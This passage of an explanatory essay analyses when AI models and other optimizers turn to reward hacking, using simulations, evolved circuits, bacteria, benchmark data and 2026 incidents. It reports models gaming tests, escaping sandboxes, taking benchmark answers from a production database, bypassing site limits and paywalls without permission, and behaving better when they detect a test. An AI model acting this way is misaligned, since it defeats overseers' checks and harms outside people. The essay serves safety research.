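The last of these surprised the researchers, who had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. A seeker could drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they held moved with them. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

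Surfing depended on a feature of the physics that the designers had not meant to be part of the game. But it stayed inside the simulation, so it was not an outside lever in the way that an altered timer is. It came late, after the hiders had blocked the ordinary way in, as we would expect from the simple argument.

But surfing was also hard to find. A seeker had to fetch a box, take it to the right place, climb up, hold on and steer. It earned no extra reward until it could see a hider. The gap of 270 million games between the locked ramps and the first surfing could be due to this difficulty as much as to the loss of better options.

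The remaining exploits may also have appeared late partly because the researchers had already removed the ones that agents found quickly. OpenAI writes that agents often exploited the environment or its physics in unintended ways while the researchers were building it. Baker and colleagues mention hiders that ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes, and the final rules took 10 points from agents that strayed too far.

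In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around it, but the hiders never did. Instead, they learned to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move.

### A circuit that used stray physical effects

Adrian Thompson presented an even clearer exception at a conference in 1996. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used artificial evolution to configure a small part of a chip, a grid of 100 cells that could each act as a simple logic gate. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. A computer tested 50 configurations at a time on the real chip, measured how differently each responded to the two tones, and bred the next generation mainly from the better ones.

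The chip's designers meant each cell to output one of two voltages, representing 0 and 1. By generation 220, the best circuit's output contained a ripple too fast for the chip to produce by switching between those voltages. That circuit still did little more than copy its input, so nearly all the improvement was still to come. The best circuit's output didn't become completely clean until around generation 4,100.

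The final circuit also depended on cells with no wired path to its output. When Thompson fixed the output of one of these cells at a constant value, the circuit performed much worse. He thought the cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. He tested the cells only in the final circuit, so nobody knows when during evolution the circuits began to depend on them.

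Such effects make a circuit too complicated to understand, so human engineers avoid them. They divide the circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect each other, in effect building the nearly decomposable systems that Simon described. Thompson's procedure made random changes and measured the results, which didn't require understanding the circuit, so a stray electrical effect was no harder to exploit than an intended one. The order in the simple argument depends on outside levers being harder to use at first, which wasn't true here.

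Evolution also had no easy conventional solution available, because Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no external timing components. Many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson wanted evolution to use whatever the silicon could do, so the stray effects were as welcome as the faster processor in the company example and would not count as reward hacking.

### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

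The closest match to a switch point comes from biology. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which have been evolving in flasks in his laboratory ever since. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) describes how the bacteria live on a limited supply of glucose in a liquid that also contains citrate, which they originally could not use as food. The citrate is part of a 1950 recipe for the liquid, and it is about twelve times as concentrated as the glucose.

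One of the twelve populations began to use citrate after about 31,500 generations. To find out why this took so long, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, put the first necessary mutation into earlier members of the same population. It raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, close to the smallest difference their method could detect, and by about 2% in the cells where it finally took hold.

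The first mutation towards using citrate therefore probably gave some advantage from the beginning, but other mutations gave more. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* puts the typical fitness gain in Lenski's populations at about 70% over 50,000 generations. While large improvements in growth on glucose were still available, cells with those improvements would outcompete cells with a small advantage from citrate. Leon and colleagues conclude that adaptation had to slow down before the new ability could survive long enough for further mutations to improve it. By 33,000 generations, cells that could use citrate fully had taken over the population.

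Leon and colleagues write about evolution, not AI, and do not make the comparison with a switch point themselves, but their numbers fit it well. The return on the new resource was small and fairly similar at the two ends of this history, while the competing returns shrank until it could exceed them. Using citrate was not cheating, since the experiment set the bacteria no task beyond growing.

In 11 of 23 other strains from earlier in the population's history, the citrate mutation was harmful, and in five of them it reduced fitness by more than 20%. Some of the changes that helped the bacteria live on glucose had made the first step towards using citrate harmful, and later mutations had to reverse that effect. Progress inside a domain can therefore temporarily remove an outside lever as well as delay its use.

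Slower progress was not enough to produce citrate use either. The other eleven populations lived in the same liquid and had improved by similar amounts, but none had evolved the ability to use citrate after 30 years.

### The part played by chance

Training and evolution can only reinforce what has already happened. Neither can deliberately put effort into finding a lever, so the fixed discovery cost in the earlier model becomes the time it takes for one to turn up by chance.

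Each of Wu and Tang's training runs produced 51,200 answers. If a model wrote a successful hack once in every 1,000 answers, a run would contain about 51 hacks, and training could start to reinforce the hack early. The chance of a run containing even one would be about 40% at a rate of one in 100,000, and 5% at one in a million.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the outcome depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger an error than on how often the checker errs. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain word or phrase. The damage followed the product of how often the model initially used the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger brought. With the trigger "python", the share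 of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. With "Certainly" as an opening word, it levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect.

The arithmetic tasks were equally hard in all these cases, so the difference came from the triggers. Chance matters even when the trigger is the same. Gupta and Joshi report that another group trained a model on math problems with a language model as the judge, in ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

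When hacking appears during training varies for the same reasons. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi compare, the reward stopped tracking real performance at about step 250 with one checker and about step 450 with another, while Wu and Tang's models returned to hacking at about step 25. Slowing honest progress can make hacking start earlier, as the limit on rewarded answers did. But the timing depends at least as much on how hard a lever is to find and whether the search finds it by chance. Two runs can plateau at the same level of honest performance and still end differently because only one of them has ever produced a successful hack.

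## Whether more capable models use outside levers more or less often

A more capable model can do more of a task honestly, but it can also find and use outside levers that a weaker model would miss. People also give it harder tasks, and its developer may have trained it not to cheat. Some of these differences make it more likely to use outside levers and others make it less likely, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a new model will use them more often than the last one.

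### How capability moves the switch point

In the first worked example, honest work earns up to 100 points and a lever earns half a point per unit of effort, so the optimizer switches to the lever after 30 units. A new model that does the honest work twice as fast, but is no better at using the lever, would earn 97.5 points honestly before switching, up from 95. But it would switch sooner, after 18 units, because it uses up the easy improvements faster. A model with better ideas, whose honest work could earn up to 200 points, would both earn more points before switching and switch later, after about 37 units.

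The benefit of skill is clearer when a test has a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 90 points and nothing above that counts. The faster model passes honestly in less than 12 units and has no reason to continue. A model that works at a tenth of the original speed would need 230 units to pass honestly, but only about 149 if it stops honest work at 50 points and gets the other 40 from the lever. Greater skill can therefore remove cheating from a test even if the model is as ready to cheat as before.

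Skill also raises the lever's return. If that return doubles to one point per unit while the work stays the same, the switch comes after 23 units, with 90 points earned. Skill makes the lever easier to find too, so the search delays the switch less.

There is some evidence that stronger models find more outside levers. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST, the US standards agency, identified three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer online and one in which o3 did. It found no such cases for the other models it tested, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Four cases are very few, and the number of attempts varied between models. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a broader change from older systems, which mostly came across hacks by accident, to recent models, which often reason about how people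 will evaluate them and then cheat in several steps.

A model that is twice as good as an older one at both the work and the lever behaves like the older model with twice the budget. With 25 units to spend, the older model would put them all into honest work, while the new one would put 15 into the work and 10 into the lever.

If the company then assigns a task that is twice as hard, honest progress returns to its old speed, but the lever still returns twice as much per unit of effort as it used to. Training against cheating can offset this. If it makes the model act as if each unit of effort on the lever subtracted half a point, the lever's net return falls back to half a point and the switch point returns to 30.

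| Model and task | Switch point | Points from the work at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 95 |
| Twice as fast at the work | 18 | 97.5 |
| Twice as good with the lever | 23 | 90 |
| Twice as good at both | 15 | 95 |
| Twice as good at both, on a task twice as hard | 23 | 90 |
| The same, after training against cheating | 30 | 95 |

The capability threshold that Wang and Huang conjecture would need the lever's advantage to outgrow whatever training adds to its cost.

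### Solving more problems and cheating on fewer

*EvilGenie* (released in November 2025, updated in May 2026) compares how often coding agents cheat with how many of 154 hard programming contest problems they solve. An agent has ten minutes to work in a folder that contains most of the tests, so it can copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers kept some tests hidden and used language models and human reviewers to identify cheating.

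On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, solved 77% honestly and copied in answers once. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, solved 42% honestly and copied in answers three times. The stronger agent cheated less, but it also had fewer unsolved problems to cheat on. Codex copied in answers on 3.0% of the problems it didn't solve honestly (1 of 33), and Claude Code on 3.6% (3 of 84). Those rates are almost the same, but with so few cases a real difference could easily exist.

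The comparison changes if it includes partial solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs correctly but always returns 0 for large ones. Claude Code submitted 30 of these and Codex submitted one. The researchers considered them undesirable but didn't count them as reward hacking, because some could be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve.

Nine other problems had faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct answers. Codex copied in answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. Codex's low rate of copying on problems with sound tests therefore didn't hold where honest work was unlikely to pass.

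The researchers also ran ten models in the same set-up. Hack rates generally fell as solve rates rose, most clearly among Anthropic's reasoning models, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood out for cheating on the problems without faults, while o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than it did on the faulty ones.

Hack rates can fall even when cheating has only moved to harder tasks, as the researchers warn it may have. Suppose two models both cheat on 1% of the tasks they can solve and 20% of those they can't. If the older model can solve half of a benchmark, its hack rate is 10.5%. If the newer one can solve 95%, its rate is just under 2%. The rate is about four fifths lower, although both models cheat equally often on tasks they can't solve. If people then give the newer model harder tasks and it can solve only half of them, its rate returns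 to 10.5%.

One comparison supports the same conclusion. METR recorded GPT-5 cheating in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%), on tasks that *EvilGenie* describes as more complex than its own. *EvilGenie* recorded one case in 145 (0.7%) for Codex, but chance could explain the difference.

### Similar success, different training

Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that hack rates depend more on training than on the ability to complete tasks. On the standard tasks, they ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

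| Model | Success rate | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, yet only o3 cheated. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small group.

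The two DeepSeek models are the closest comparison, because they share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero cheated more in all four families of tasks, by 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points. Its success rate was only 3.4 points higher, so greater ability is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

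Thaman does not attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning, because the rest of the two models' later training also differed. R1-Zero did not receive the supervised training that V3 did, and this could have made R1-Zero more likely to cheat even if reinforcement learning had taught it no hacks.

At each of the four developers, the model trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more. OpenAI's cheating rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 6.8% for o1 and 11.8% for o3. Anthropic's fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evidently, a developer can make its models more capable without making them cheat more on a given set of tasks.

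Longer assignments may undo some of this. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, hack rates rose sharply once a chain had five steps. The fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data. Developers increasingly give their strongest models long assignments of this kind.

Other comparisons disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, reports that more capable models generally cheated more in tests by the coding company Cursor, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern, except in Claude models. In SpecBench, another coding benchmark, more capable models cheated less. The exceptions involve different developers in different tests, so the influence of training also varies between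 kinds of task.

### The lowest and highest rates in late 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a hack rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for two other widely used models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

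Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and says it has full editorial control over the results. It also sells safety testing to the companies it ranks, and its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. But its customers include xAI and Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, so its business ties don't obviously explain the ranking.

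Repeated runs can precisely measure a model's behaviour in 25 scenarios, but they don't test other kinds of lever. Even an agent with a low rate of cheating is likely to cheat at least once if it has enough opportunities. If it has an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 similar opportunities, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. Gray Swan makes a similar point, and TechRadar quotes it as recommending a rate "very close to 0%".

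### Blocked and difficult tasks in open environments

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied models that had many more ways to score. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of letters and numbers by attacking a simulated computer system. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes beyond the stated scope or breaks the rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that runs the test.

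Britain's AISI found no clear trend with capability in how often models tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of a model's training have a large influence. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried in some runs and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures count detected attempts, including failed ones, so they aren't directly comparable with rates of successful cheating.

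AISI staff had misconfigured one task, which made it impossible. The model persisted and tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. It did no damage and obtained no information.

A more serious case became public the same month. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models attempt advanced attacks on software. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got out of their isolated environment and took test solutions from the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

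The models used a substantial amount of computing just to get internet access, before they could look for any answers. Most earlier models probably lacked the skill to gain anything from that much computing. But the models' greater skill coincided with a difficult task and a reduced tendency to refuse cyberattacks, which OpenAI had lowered so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI's account includes no measure of the models' honest progress before they looked elsewhere, so it doesn't establish that they had reached a switch point.

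Habit may also have contributed. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months, and that OpenAI continued training them after discovering and patching the problem. If such actions raised their scores, training would have made the models more likely to look for similar opportunities.

On July 28, AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters.

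Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic began reviewing records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure and published further findings in October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

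| Model | Task | Obstacle | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Do calculations with a university's public analysis tool | The tool returned an error | Ran the calculations on the university's server without permission |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Work out where someone took a photo | It couldn't click on a government property map | Queried the map's server directly |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Get data for a statistics task | A state agency charged for the data | Obtained the data without paying |
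| Unreleased model | Fill in a practice copy of a government form | The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident | Submitted the real form |

In the first three cases, the model used an outside lever to do its assigned work, so this wasn't reward hacking. A benchmark that tests only for faked success would miss such cases. They resemble the faster processor in the company example, except that nobody had given the model permission.

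Not every incident involved a blocked task. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and it seems to have been making up sample content. So a model can cause unintended effects outside its task even if it isn't very capable and has honest options available.

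Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. The incidents show what models can do with internet access, but we can't calculate hack rates from them without knowing how often models met similar obstacles and stopped.

### A higher price or tests that are too easy

Two explanations could reconcile the low rates on some benchmarks with these incidents. Training may have discouraged outside levers enough that the best models now rarely use them, and the incidents are exceptions. Or the benchmarks may be so easy for these models that they succeed through honest work before they would turn to a lever.

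The differences between developers support the first explanation. Grok 4.7 cheated about half the time in Gray Swan's scenarios, which would be unlikely if the scenarios were too easy to give capable models a reason to cheat. Thaman's results for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 are even harder to attribute to easy tasks, because the two models had almost the same success rate.

But what deters a model on one task may not deter it on another. Claude Opus 4.5, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated occasionally on the hard versions of Thaman's tasks. Gray Swan found the lowest hack rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%, in a group of OpenAI and Anthropic models that includes GPT-6 Astra. In September, however, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results could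 be correct if training has made GPT-6 Astra less likely to fake success but not less likely to exceed its authority.

A fixed penalty also deters less as levers improve. In the last row of the table on switch points, training subtracts half a point from a lever that returns one point per unit. If the next model gets two points per unit from the lever, the net return is 1.5 points. If its tasks are again hard enough to cancel its greater speed, it switches after 19 units, with 85 points earned, even though training still subtracts half a point.

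Some people doubt that OpenAI's training improved so much so quickly. According to Rogero, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that GPT-6 Astra probably had similar training, so OpenAI would have needed new techniques to correct serious reward hacking within a couple of months. This argument is a reason for caution, but it rests on guesses about how OpenAI trained the two models. Gray Swan's later measurements are more direct evidence about behaviour, at least in its own scenarios.

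Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to safety report passages that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model avoids cheating mainly when it thinks someone is checking, it will cheat less often on a benchmark than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

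Researchers could separate the two main explanations by matching tasks to each model's ability. They would first measure how often an older and a newer model solve each task with the lever removed. They would then restore the lever and compare the two models on tasks that each had solved 90%, 50% and 10% of the time without it. If training has made models less inclined to cheat, the newer model should cheat less at every level. If newer models cheat less only because the benchmarks have become too easy for them, the two models should cheat about equally often on tasks that are equally hard for them.

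To isolate the effect of training against cheating, researchers would also need to compare the same model before and after that training. The DeepSeek comparison comes close, but the two models differed in too many other ways. The tests should include levers that produce real results but that agents lack permission to use, as in Anthropic's cases, and should give agents enough time to run out of easy improvements. *EvilGenie* acknowledges that its ten-minute limit may have hidden some cheating, though more time might also have let agents find honest solutions.

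Developers could supply the missing evidence from ordinary use by publishing how often agents met an obstacle and how often they then stopped, asked for help or worked around it. If workarounds were as rare in ordinary use as in the matched tests, the low rates would probably not be due to models recognizing that they were being tested.
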